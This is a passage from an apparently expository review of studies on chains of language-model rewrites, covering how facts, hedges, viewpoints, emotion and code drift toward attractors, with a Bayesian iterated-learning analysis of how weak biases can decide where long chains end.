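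Newer studies investigate the origins of convergence by asking a model the same question many times and measuring how much its answers vary. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the fine-tuned model's into 3.58. The paper concludes that fine-tuning causes the narrowing. But it grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two answers with the same meaning could count as different.

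*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) complicates that conclusion. In the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models, answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. With suitable prompts, base models also converged on the preferred answers. This suggests that base models already have the tendency, and that fine-tuning makes it appear under ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning also does not always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model can be more or less varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

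A model's habits sometimes come from specific training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the fine-tuning data of one open model.

None of this directly explains an attractor in a chain, because a model that gives nearly the same answer whenever someone asks it for a story may still preserve most of a story it has to rephrase. It is probably most relevant to chains with loose instructions, where the model has to supply most of the content itself.

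### Newer models and other kinds of text

All six models in the telephone-game study date from 2023 and 2024, and most were small even then. In the main experiment, each chain used one model and one instruction throughout, whereas a real text might be summarized, translated and then turned into an email. When Geng and colleagues alternated between rephrasing prompts, they got more distinct sentences, but some sentences still recurred.

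In studies of single rewrites, models made some kinds of text more positive and others more negative. *CLEAR* (2025) had models improve written arguments, and the English ones became more negative while a set of short German ones became much more positive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays increased both positive language, by 37–54%, and negative language, by 24–38%. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), models rephrased doctors' replies to patients, and Mixtral raised the share with a caring tone from 33% to 92% in one dataset.

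These results don't necessarily contradict each other, since a single attractor can make some collections of texts more positive and others more negative. Different genres might also have different attractors. Averages from a single rewrite can't distinguish these possibilities, and no study has yet repeated the full design of Perez and colleagues on current models. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), five successive rewrites shifted the certainty of claims further than one did, which is some evidence that newer models also accumulate changes.

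In a creative task, by contrast, a distinctive beginning can still matter a good deal after a handful of steps. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Every contributor also saw the original writing prompt, so these were not strict transmission chains. Human judges found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were more alike. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories became more diverse, and the difference lasted through all the later stages. AI agents mostly kept and elaborated what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it.

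### Tidying code five times

Program code is easier to compare than prose, because a computer can check exactly which lines changed. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files for readability five times in a row at temperature zero. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The share of lines that stayed the same rose from 45% in the first round to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four.

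The researchers also made two altered versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. They concluded that all three versions converged on a shared form. They have strong evidence that the versions settled down, but weaker evidence that they converged. All three versions grew from an average of 56 lines of code to about 73, and from about three methods (named blocks of code) to about six. Because they started with the same numbers, this shows that they drifted in parallel. The original and the comment-free version became less similar, and their similarity score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. The scores for the other two pairs rose only from about 0.85 to 0.87.

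The number of comments within the code is a better sign of convergence. The versions with comments started at 1.3 per file and the comment-free version started at zero, but all ended near 0.2. However, the total number of comment lines still differed after five rounds.

### Rewriting programs without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran much longer chains. Their question came from evolutionary programming, in which a system repeatedly alters programs, now often with a language model, and keeps the ones that work best. If the programs become alike, the cause could be the selection or the model. The researchers removed selection by accepting every valid program, useful or not.

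The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a tiny language of conditions, loops, sensor tests and moves. At each of 300 steps, a model received the current program, the rules of the language and an instruction to change the program. If the output broke the rules, the model had to try again. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at temperature 1.0 with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains.

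Gurkan and colleagues counted both distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but leave out its specific tests and actions. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the skeleton "if [test], [action], otherwise [action]". Replacing "left" with "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

The typical chain visited only about ten skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. Comparison chains, in which a simple procedure replaced a random part of the program with random code, visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, so the language itself allowed much more variety.

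The wording of the instruction mattered enormously. The researchers repeated four instructions 30 times each from the same starting program, and the results were consistent from run to run:

| Instruction | Distinct programs (mean) | Distinct skeletons (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
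| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Gurkan and colleagues interpret the low counts as convergence toward attractors, but this is doubtful for the lowest counts. The counts include the starting program, so a chain with one skeleton never left its original structure. Such a chain depends completely on where it began, which is the opposite of a strong attractor in the telephone-game study. The model may also be simply following the instruction, because swapping "left" for "right" is a small mutation. A direct test would be whether chains from the three starting programs ended in similar places, but the study doesn't report this.

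Obedience to the instructions can't explain every result, however. One instruction asked for a program that "introduces a change to the existing structure", yet its three chains visited only 7, 4 and 7 skeletons in 300 steps. The model kept returning to a few structures even though the instruction called for a new one each time. This is much better evidence of a bias in the model, though it doesn't show whether different starting programs lead to the same structures.

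The researchers then tried four instructions on seven models, with one chain for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini produced up to 301, with 225 skeletons, when reasoning was switched on, which lets it work through a problem before answering. No program repeated in that chain. Reasoning also increased variety in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. So repetition is common in these chains but not inevitable, and a result from one model can be badly wrong for another.

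Many of the chains also alternated between two programs, like the paraphrasing chains that switch between two wordings. Others produced nearly identical programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a quite different group and stayed there. A chain that looks stable after 50 steps may therefore still move to quite different programs later.

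## What survives of facts, hedges, viewpoints and emotion

Two versions of a report can match in length, tone and reading difficulty but have quite different content. To track changes in content, researchers have to list what the original contains and check later versions against the list. Psychologists had already prepared such material for human chains, and early experiments with ChatGPT reused it.

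### Early chains with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield took material from five studies in which people had passed on certain kinds of content more readily than others. They gave it to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT with an instruction to make the story shorter, omitting information if necessary. Each experiment had five chains of three steps. The researchers had preregistered their analysis, which means that they committed to it before seeing the results. ChatGPT had the same preferences as people in all five experiments:

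| Material | Kept more often | Kept less often | Approximate difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wife's evening and dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that don't | 6 points |
| A girl's flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| A student's affair and daily life | Social information | Non-social information | 32 points |
| A consumer report | Threats, such as sprained ankles | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
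| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange details | Other details | 8 points |

The two largest differences can be explained fairly well without a bias. An affair with a professor is the main event of its story, and a friend who wants to buy running shoes needs to know that they can cause injuries, so any good summary would keep these details. The flight story is better evidence of a bias. It contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively, although the kinder interpretation would have been just as short.

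Most of the change happened in the first step. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. They had people and ChatGPT retell 116 short stories three times, with identical instructions. ChatGPT summarized each story competently in its first retelling and then changed little, while 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new.

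One of those stories is about a lonely man who likes to talk politics with his neighbors. The neighbors escape by claiming that they have work to do. ChatGPT's first version presented this excuse as the real reason, saying that they "politely decline due to work", and the later versions kept that reason.

When a transmission chain changes a claim, readers come away with a false belief about what the original text reported. Shortening the text only leaves out details, and what remains is still true to the original. Many measurements of content loss don't distinguish changed claims from omitted details.

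Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of these biases to persist in later models, because the training was similar, but warned that their results might not generalize. More recent chains with a Gemini model, described below, made negative texts less negative. These chains used different texts and a different instruction, so they don't refute the earlier finding, but today's models may no longer be biased toward bad news.

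### Facts lost in translation

The translation chains in which a fined lorry driver became a compensated car were part of a much larger experiment by Mohamed and colleagues. They took 150 documents of 100–200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate them into another language and back 100 times.

The researchers measured factual accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into small factual statements. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked each statement against the original document. The score is the share of statements that the original supports, so a text that lost half its facts but kept the rest accurate could still score 1. A low score means that the chain has changed or invented claims.

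For the news articles, the average slopes of the score were:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These numbers are only useful for comparing languages, because a loss of 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would add up to almost four times the length of the scale.

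Mohamed and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely a language resembles English and how much of it the models saw in training. These two explanations are hard to separate here, because French, German and Dutch are close to English and also common in training data. They also note that the three languages that did best use the Latin script, but script can't be the main explanation, because Vietnamese uses it too and its chains did clearly worse.

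In the most complicated chains, the text passed through several languages, and a randomly chosen model did each translation. With French and Thai, the score fell to 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. When Chinese and German were added, the score fell slightly faster at first, to 0.054 after ten rounds. However, each round then had five translations instead of three, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using more languages. Mixing the two models wasn't always harmful. In chains through Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone.

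A chain doesn't need an exotic language to change a claim. One news item, sent through French 100 times, concerned fines that European football's governing body had imposed on two national associations. At almost zero temperature, the final text still reported that fans had booed the national anthems. At temperature 0.75, it reported that the anthems themselves "were deemed offensive". (Lower temperatures and stricter prompts generally slowed the loss.)

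When the models rephrased 30 news articles in English instead of translating them, factual accuracy fell steadily and had not leveled off after 100 steps, so there is no sign here of an attractor for facts. These models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and a newer model might do much better.

### What remained of the library story

Ghafouri and Ferrara used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, at temperature 1. They ran five studies with the same instruction to share the important parts, and the first used the library story.

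About two-thirds of the 26 tracked details disappeared within 20 steps, and the number remaining then stayed near nine. The city's name survived in every chain, and the sum of money and the quantities also often survived. The city council survived in half of the chains, dates in 35% and the vote count in 30%. Hedges and claims disappeared first, with half of them gone after one step. Half of the quotations, percentages and durations were gone within three steps.

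Because the texts became much shorter but stayed on topic, Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains delete information without replacing it. The final version they later showed to human readers casts doubt on this. It included a warning of "a high probability of schedule delays and potential budget overruns of up to 40%".

In the original, a park project had exceeded its budget by 40% in 2019. The chain turned that figure into an upper limit for the libraries. One councilman who voted against the plan had thought delays were likely, and the final text presented his opinion as a fact about the project. It also gave January 2024 as the start of work, although the original gave no year.

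The tracked details included "40%", so a count of surviving details would probably include it. The tracked hedge "likely to increase" would probably count as lost, although "potential" expresses similar uncertainty. The count of nine surviving details is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the story shrank, but a poor guide to how accurate the rest was. One printed example can't show how often such changes occurred in the 100 chains.

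### How a hedge disappears

Suppose the councilman's claim is "The councilman thinks the project is likely to exceed its budget." An agent that keeps only the important parts might shorten this to "The councilman warns that the project will exceed its budget," and the next agent might shorten that to "The project will exceed its budget." Every version is a complete sentence, so nothing shows the next agent that a word is missing.

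Now suppose the chain starts with "It is an irrefutable fact that the project will exceed its budget." The first six words are the easiest to drop, and without them the sentence again becomes "The project will exceed its budget." Cutting a sentence down to its central claim therefore makes hedged text more certain and overconfident text less certain.

In their second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "merely hypothetical" to "mathematical fact", and ran each through 100 chains. On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended near 4.4. The four hedged texts rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five assertive ones fell by 1.3 to 2.6.

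Certainty shows one of the clearest attractors in any of these studies. The average gap between the five less certain and the five more certain texts shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. About 8% of the initial difference remained, which corresponds to an attractor strength of roughly 0.92. The individual chains also ended close together. The remaining gap equals 0.45 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the final scores was about half a point.

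Deletion alone probably doesn't explain where the attractor lies. Its score of 4.4 is only slightly above the 4.1 of the highest-scoring hedged text, and a text with neither hedges nor emphasis should presumably score higher than 4.4. The agents also seem to add mild hedges, such as the "potential" in the library story.

All ten texts were about the same topic, sweeteners, which makes the position hard to interpret. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe it as a default level of certainty that emerges regardless of the original claim's status. But the model may instead be adjusting the text to match the mixed evidence on sweeteners. If so, a chain about whether smoking causes cancer should end with much more certainty. Testing the same ten levels of certainty on a settled question would distinguish the two explanations.

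Texts can also end up similarly certain but differ in content. Of two final versions that readers later saw, the one that had started out assertive said that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. The one that had started out hedged said that sweeteners may not work as well as many hope, because people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. Its original had said only that "preferences might simply shift elsewhere". Over the chain, this vague aside became a specific finding credited to "recent research".

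Other studies mostly find that certainty increases. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had five newer models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist named chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual X-ray, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. When Claude 4.5 (H) repeatedly paraphrased the radiology sentences, certainty had increased in 20% of cases after one step and in 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the shift came in the first step.

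An attractor at moderate certainty could produce this pattern, since most cautious medical sentences would start below it. The radiology result is still worrying, because a radiologist who writes "may" usually has a reason to. An instruction to select the important parts can't explain the result, since the models only had to paraphrase. The scores came from a judge model, but its ratings agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did.

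Summaries can also overstate how widely a result applies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared human-written summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The study didn't test summaries of summaries, so it can't show whether repetition makes the problem worse.

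### Viewpoints become a framework

The third study followed one text about how organizations should handle personal data. The text covered three perspectives (the benefits of access, the risks of misuse, and public trust) and ended with the point that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, and 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off.

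Words such as "framework" and "pillars" also became 74% more common, and instructional language nearly tripled. One original text described people who disagreed. Its final version attributed no opinions to anyone and presented the subject as a management problem, with a numbered list of "three primary trade-offs" such as "Utility vs. Security".

The 0.91 figure probably overstates the loss of content, because Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a perspective as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared. The numbered list still included operational capability, misuse and trust, so the topics had survived better than the viewpoints.

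A judge model also rated how far each text had become a framework, from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. This average is misleading because the chains mostly split into two groups. Somewhat more than half became full frameworks, and most of the others changed very little in this respect. The final standard deviation was 1.88, close to the maximum of about 1.98 for that mean, which would require every score to be either 1 or 5.

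The same calculation shows that some texts advocated strongly. The average advocacy score was only 1.88 out of 5, but the standard deviation was 1.46, so some texts must have scored 5. Most chains stayed neutral, and a minority ended up telling the reader what to do.

### Do strong arguments push out weak ones?

The fourth study used two texts, each with two arguments for a policy and two against. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, the other about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. On each side, one argument was strong and one weak, based on earlier research on which considerations occur to people and persuade them. A judge model confirmed the ranking.

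Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how well each argument survived by the share of eight listed words and phrases that remained. After 100 steps, the strong arguments scored 0.25 on average and the weak ones 0.14. When each argument was passed along alone, the gap was 0.04 for housing, and for the speaker the weak arguments scored slightly higher. Competition lowered the weak arguments' scores by 15 percentage points and the strong ones' by 3, but with only eight arguments this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

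The chains showed little sign of political slant. Arguments for the policies scored 0.19 and arguments against them 0.20. The researchers conclude that such chains filter arguments by quality, not ideology.

The word lists are a reason to doubt the part about quality. The list for the safety argument contains both "physical safety" and "safety", so the label "Physical Safety" alone scores two out of eight, or 0.25. "Free Expression" also scores two. The labels of the two weak arguments, "Educational Value" and "Institutional Reputation", score only one each if the words are matched literally. A text that only listed the four labels would therefore give the strong arguments a lead of 0.125, close to the 0.133 measured for the speaker text.

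The final version that readers saw was such a list, a "four-pillar framework" with all four labels and no reasons for any of them. None of the arguments survived in that text, so it isn't a case of strong arguments outlasting weak ones. Other chains may have favored the strong arguments, but the published scores are not enough to establish this.

The result on political slant is less affected, because each side had one strong and one weak argument. But two issues are too few to rule out a slant on other issues.

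### Emotion, and the effect of one different instruction

For the fifth study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about a new job in Seattle, from a flat announcement to one that began "I'M SHAKING". A judge model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. All five ratings fell over 100 steps, and the two that started highest fell by more than three points each, to 1.50 and 3.65.

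Emotion clearly faded in these chains, but the results don't show that it settles at a common level. The researchers compare the process to a thermostat set to about 2, but the calmest post started at 2.30 and fell to 1.06. The post that started second most intense also ended calmer than the one that started second calmest.

A second set of posts expressed five different emotions. The judge model decided which of the five was dominant, first during the chain and then after one extra step, in which the model had to share the information with a human reader:

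| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | After the extra step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

After 100 steps, the judge classified 61% of the disgusted posts as hopeful and 33% as anxious. Some of this may be because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions and could not answer "none", so a neutral report about someone starting a new job would probably count as hopeful. But the disgust did fade, from 5.0 to about 1.6 on a separate intensity scale of 0 to 5.

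Most surprisingly, the last column shows that anxiety survived 100 relays between AI agents almost unchanged, but that one more step with a different audience removed it from most of the texts, usually replacing it with hope. The same extra step did not change the number of facts in the library story. At least for emotion, changing the instruction once can thus have more effect than repeating the old one a hundred times.

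These results differ from earlier ones. Breithaupt and colleagues had people rate the emotions in their 116 stories, and the ratings stayed very stable in both human and ChatGPT chains. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, people also preserved how surprising a story was, even when they changed the facts.

The starting texts may explain much of the difference. Breithaupt's writers had to avoid explicit emotion words, so the events conveyed the emotion, and a summary that included the events preserved it. In the Gemini study, the events were always the same, and the emotion came from capital letters, exclamation marks and phrases such as "putrid hellhole", which an agent can easily treat as unimportant.

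### What readers remembered and trusted

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each type of text. Some read the original, and others read a version that had gone through 100 steps plus the extra step for a human reader. Each relayed version was one example from one chain, so the experiments show how people reacted to a few particular texts. Having many participants doesn't make those texts representative.

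Readers of the original library story answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for readers of the relayed version. Most readers of the relayed version still knew the cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%). Only 2% gave the right number of new jobs, which their text no longer mentioned. A careful reader who chose the answer "This information was not provided" to that question lost a point. The lower score therefore mainly measures what the text left out, not how well people remembered it.

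The fourth question asked who had called the timeline unrealistic, and only 1% of participants named the councilman. As printed, the question offered three names, and only the mayor's remained in the relayed text. If participants saw the question in that form, nearly all of them attributed a critic's objection to someone else, probably the mayor, who was about to sign the plan. That false belief would be more serious than not knowing the number of jobs.

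Readers rated the relayed story as less sufficient for forming an opinion (2.86 against 3.49 on a 7-point scale), but their support for the project didn't change reliably.

The most striking claim, based on the sweetener texts, is that relaying makes texts more credible. Trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 for the hedged text and from 3.19 to 4.36 for the assertive one. But the originals were almost caricatures. The hedged text said it was "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and the assertive one said their effect on weight was an "irrefutable fact". People were right to trust the calmer versions more. Because the experiment didn't start with ordinary writing, it doesn't show that a chain gives such writing unearned credibility.

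Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that readers of the relayed texts were no more willing to use sweeteners, which they take as a sign that credibility did not translate into persuasion. For the hedged text, willingness fell slightly, from 2.93 to 2.53. But relaying had turned that text into an argument that sweeteners may not work, so one would expect willingness to fall if the text persuaded people.

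The results about balance are more convincing. Agreement that the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 for the campus speaker text, and fell less for the data text. Readers of the speaker text were as likely as before to support the invitation but less confident in their view. This makes sense, because the text named four considerations but gave no arguments.

Relayed posts also seemed much less genuine, but by then they no longer had the form of posts. The flat announcement had become a message about "a user" looking for housing near a light rail line, a detail added along the chain. Its author's last day at the old job, March 15, had become the start date of the new one.

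### Relays told to keep everything

The library story might have shrunk because language models lose information, or because they followed their instructions. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested the second possibility with short work briefs, each containing twelve facts such as names, deadlines, quantities and prohibitions. Each agent had to pass on the complete brief. Some chains used free prose and others used a structured format. The main model was DeepSeek-v4-flash.

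After six steps, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. With an added instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, none were lost. Having each agent analyze the brief before passing it on made almost no difference. When a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, relayed the brief, only 61–82% of the facts survived.

The shortness of the six-step chains can't explain the contrast, since the library chains lost half of their hedges in one step and half of their quotations within three. The instruction is the more likely reason, although the models and texts also differed. Zeng similarly concludes that chains collapse when each stage has to transform the content or when the model is weak. Running the library story with both instructions on one model would show how much of the contrast comes from the instruction.

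This is reassuring for a pipeline that only has to forward a list of facts. But Zeng didn't test hedges or viewpoints, and the radiology paraphrases suggest that certainty can shift even when an agent has no reason to cut anything. Many real handovers also have to be shorter than what came before. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what is lost in such handovers, using six models from two providers. The agents had worked out the rules of a task and had to pass them on. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and it disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the full record.

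A faithful relay also preserves errors. In chains with the small model, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often.

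## How a weak leaning can decide where a long chain ends

Papers on chains of models often warn that repetition amplifies small biases. Perez and colleagues, for example, worry about biases that are negligible in a single output. "Amplify" can mean three things here, and each needs its own evidence.

Small shifts may accumulate. If every agent makes a cautious claim slightly more certain, the hundredth version can be much more certain than the original. To show that shifts accumulate, a study has to measure the average shift at many steps and find that it keeps the same direction. A large difference between the first and last texts isn't enough, because one big change at the first step could produce it.

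A chain may turn a model's slight preference into a much stronger one. Suppose a model that can open a story with a storm or a letter chooses the storm 55% of the time, but 95% of its long chains end in a story that opens with a storm. Evidence of this effect has to include both percentages, measured on the same model.

Finally, a chain may overshoot, ending with a text more extreme than anything a single agent would write given only the topic. Testing for this requires a baseline of texts that single agents wrote from scratch. Perez and colleagues compared their final texts with the starting texts and the first outputs, neither of which is such a baseline.

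### Speed and destination

Accumulation needs only a very simple model. Let x be the value of some property, such as certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is the attractor position and k is the pull, then on average

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(m − x(t))

Each step multiplies the distance from m by 1 − k, so a fraction (1 − k)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. With k = 0.02, the chain covers 2% of the distance to m in one step, 64% in 50 steps, and 87% in 100 steps. A weaker pull slows the chain's approach to m without changing m.

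A leaning can therefore look weak either because the pull is weak or because the text is already close to the attractor. For example, two models might each raise a text from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step, the first with k = 0.02 and m = 1, and the second with k = 0.1 and m = 0.6. After 100 steps, the first model's chain is at 0.93 and the second's is at 0.60. The models look identical when tested at 0.50, but one step from 0.80 is enough to tell them apart, since the first model raises the text by 0.004 and the second lowers it by 0.02.

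This might also explain why Mistral-7B was less toxic than the smaller Llama3 model after one step but more toxic after nine. A model can change the toxicity of a text faster at first and still settle at a less extreme level.

In the telephone-game study, a regression slope s over 50 steps equals (1 − k)⁵⁰, where k is the pull per step, so a slope of 0.2 means a pull of about 3.2%. In the chains about sweeteners, 8% of the initial difference in certainty remained after 100 steps, which gives a pull of about 2.5% per step.

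These are averages, and many chains change most at the first step. If the first rewriting covered half the distance, each of the other 49 would need to cover only 1.9% of the remaining distance to produce the same slope of 0.2.

### When chance swamps the pull

Real steps also change the text at random. If these random changes are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the endpoints of long chains scatter around m with a standard deviation of

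σ / √(2k − k²)

At k = 0.02, this is about 5σ. A weak pull corrects each random change slowly, so dozens of earlier changes remain in the text at any time.

If chains start at 0.5 and have an attractor at 0.6, with k = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, their mean after 100 steps is 0.587, but individual chains scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only about 64% of them end above their starting point, so the leaning is a weak predictor of where any one chain will end.

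The leaning would also be hard to find in single outputs. The average shift at the first step is 0.002, and it would take about 2,500 rewritings to make that twice its standard error. About 33 chains of 100 steps would give equally strong evidence, but they require 3,300 rewritings. In this example, then, a large enough one-step test would detect anything a chain would. But people usually check far fewer than 2,500 outputs, so they could miss the leaning.

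### Rare changes between two options

The same equation covers a choice between two options, A and B. Suppose a step turns B into A with probability a, and A into B with probability b. The share of chains at A then moves toward a / (a + b), with a pull of a + b. (The balance between breaking and repairing programs was an example.)

The long-run split between A and B depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so even agents that copy almost perfectly can have a strong leaning as a group. If a is 0.2% and b is 0.01%, at least 99.8% of steps change nothing, but in the long run 95% of chains are at A. But if all chains start at B, the share at A takes about 330 steps to get halfway to 95%, and after 100 steps it is only 18%.

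### Learners who sample and learners who maximize

Researchers often predict such probabilities using the theory of iterated learning, which comes from the study of language evolution. A learner hears some sentences, infers which language they came from, and produces sentences for the next learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens if all learners follow Bayes' rule and share the same prior.

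Call a possible language h and the sentences d. The learner's prior P(h) is the probability of each language before any sentences arrive. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

The learner still has to choose one language. A sampler picks each language with probability equal to its posterior, so it picks a language with a posterior of 0.7 seven times out of ten. A maximizer always picks the most probable language.

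Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of samplers converge to the prior. Suppose the first speaker's language is drawn from the prior. The posterior then gives the exact probability that the speaker has each language, given the sentences the learner hears. A sampler draws its own language from these probabilities, so the learner's language has the same distribution as the speaker's. The same is true at each later step, so every learner's language is distributed according to the prior. If noise allows any language to lead to any other, the prior is the only distribution that stays the same from one learner to the next.

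A version of their two-language example shows how much depends on the learner's final choice. Suppose every learner gives language A a prior probability of 0.6 and language B 0.4. Each learner hears one word, and with probability e that word points to the language the speaker doesn't use.

Let e be 0.3. A sampler that hears a word pointing to A chooses A with probability 0.78, and one that hears a word pointing to B still chooses A with probability 0.39. Averaged over the words a speaker might produce, the probability that a step turns B into A is 0.51, and the probability that it turns A into B is 0.34. In the long run, the share of A is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.34), or 60%, which equals its prior probability.

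Clearer evidence makes transmission more faithful, but in this model the chain of samplers still ends at the prior, only more slowly. At e = 0.01, the pull falls from 85% per step to 4%, and the long-run share of A is still 60%.

Maximizers, by contrast, choose whichever language the word indicates when e = 0.3, because a word for B lowers the probability of A to 0.39. Each language then turns into the other 30% of the time, so the chain ends at 50/50 and the preference for A disappears. At e = 0.45, a word for B lowers the probability of A only to 0.55, so every learner chooses A whatever it hears, and the chain ends at 100/0. The behavior changes at e = 0.4, the prior probability of B.

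The 100/0 result exaggerates the prior, but the length of the chain has nothing to do with it. The first learner already chooses A every time, even though it believes in A only slightly more than the alternative, so testing a single agent would show a total preference.

### How gaps in the evidence favor regular languages

Exaggeration can also develop over several steps. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modeled languages that assign one of four classes to each of four meanings, much as four verbs might each take one of four past-tense endings. Of the 256 possible languages, four give every verb the same ending. The learners' prior slightly favored regularity, so each of these four had a probability of 0.58%, compared with 0.34% for a language in which every verb took a different ending.

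The learners were maximizers, and each example had a 5% chance of being wrong. The fewer examples they received, the more the regular languages took over:

| | Each fully regular language | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| After learning from 10 examples | 14.5% | 58% |
| After learning from 6 examples | 17.5% | 70% |
| After learning from 3 examples | 20.9% | 84% |

In a language with three regular verbs and one exception, three random examples miss the exception 42% of the time. If the examples cover all three regular verbs, a maximizer always gives the fourth verb the regular ending, because the fully regular language is slightly more probable than its rivals. A sampler would do so only about 30% of the time. Once the exception is gone, the maximizer can produce a new one only if it sees a wrong example, and only 14% of sets of three examples contain at least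 one.

The order in which the prior ranked the languages mattered more than its strength, which often made no difference to the result. A strong pattern at the end of a chain is therefore poor evidence of a strong leaning. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a simulation in which biological evolution left learners with only a very weak bias, yet almost everyone ended up speaking the favored type of language.

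Samplers can also exaggerate a weak leaning if they learn from several speakers. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated large populations initially split evenly between two grammars, with learners who gave one grammar a prior of 0.51. When each learner heard one utterance, 51% ended up with that grammar, but when each heard three utterances from different speakers, 97.8% did. A learner that hears two utterances of one kind and one of the other usually chooses the grammar that matches the two, so the more common grammar gains speakers in the next generation.

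Such a population amplifies majorities, including those that go against the learners' leaning. With a prior of 0.6 and three utterances, the favored grammar lost if fewer than about 45% of speakers used it at the start. Smith's learners also had to pick a single grammar for utterances that may have come from several. He suggests that learners who allowed for several grammars might again end up at the prior.

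### Coins, lifespans and false priors

Experiments with people support the basic prediction. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had participants learn how one quantity depended on another, and each participant's answers became the next participant's examples. Within four generations, the chains arrived at rising straight lines, whatever relationship they started with.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted this method to GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a man's lifespan from his current age. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the prediction and passed it to a fresh call as the man's current age. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at temperature 1. The final predictions looked much like those from human chains, and by the researchers' estimate, the lifespan chains had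 settled after two steps.

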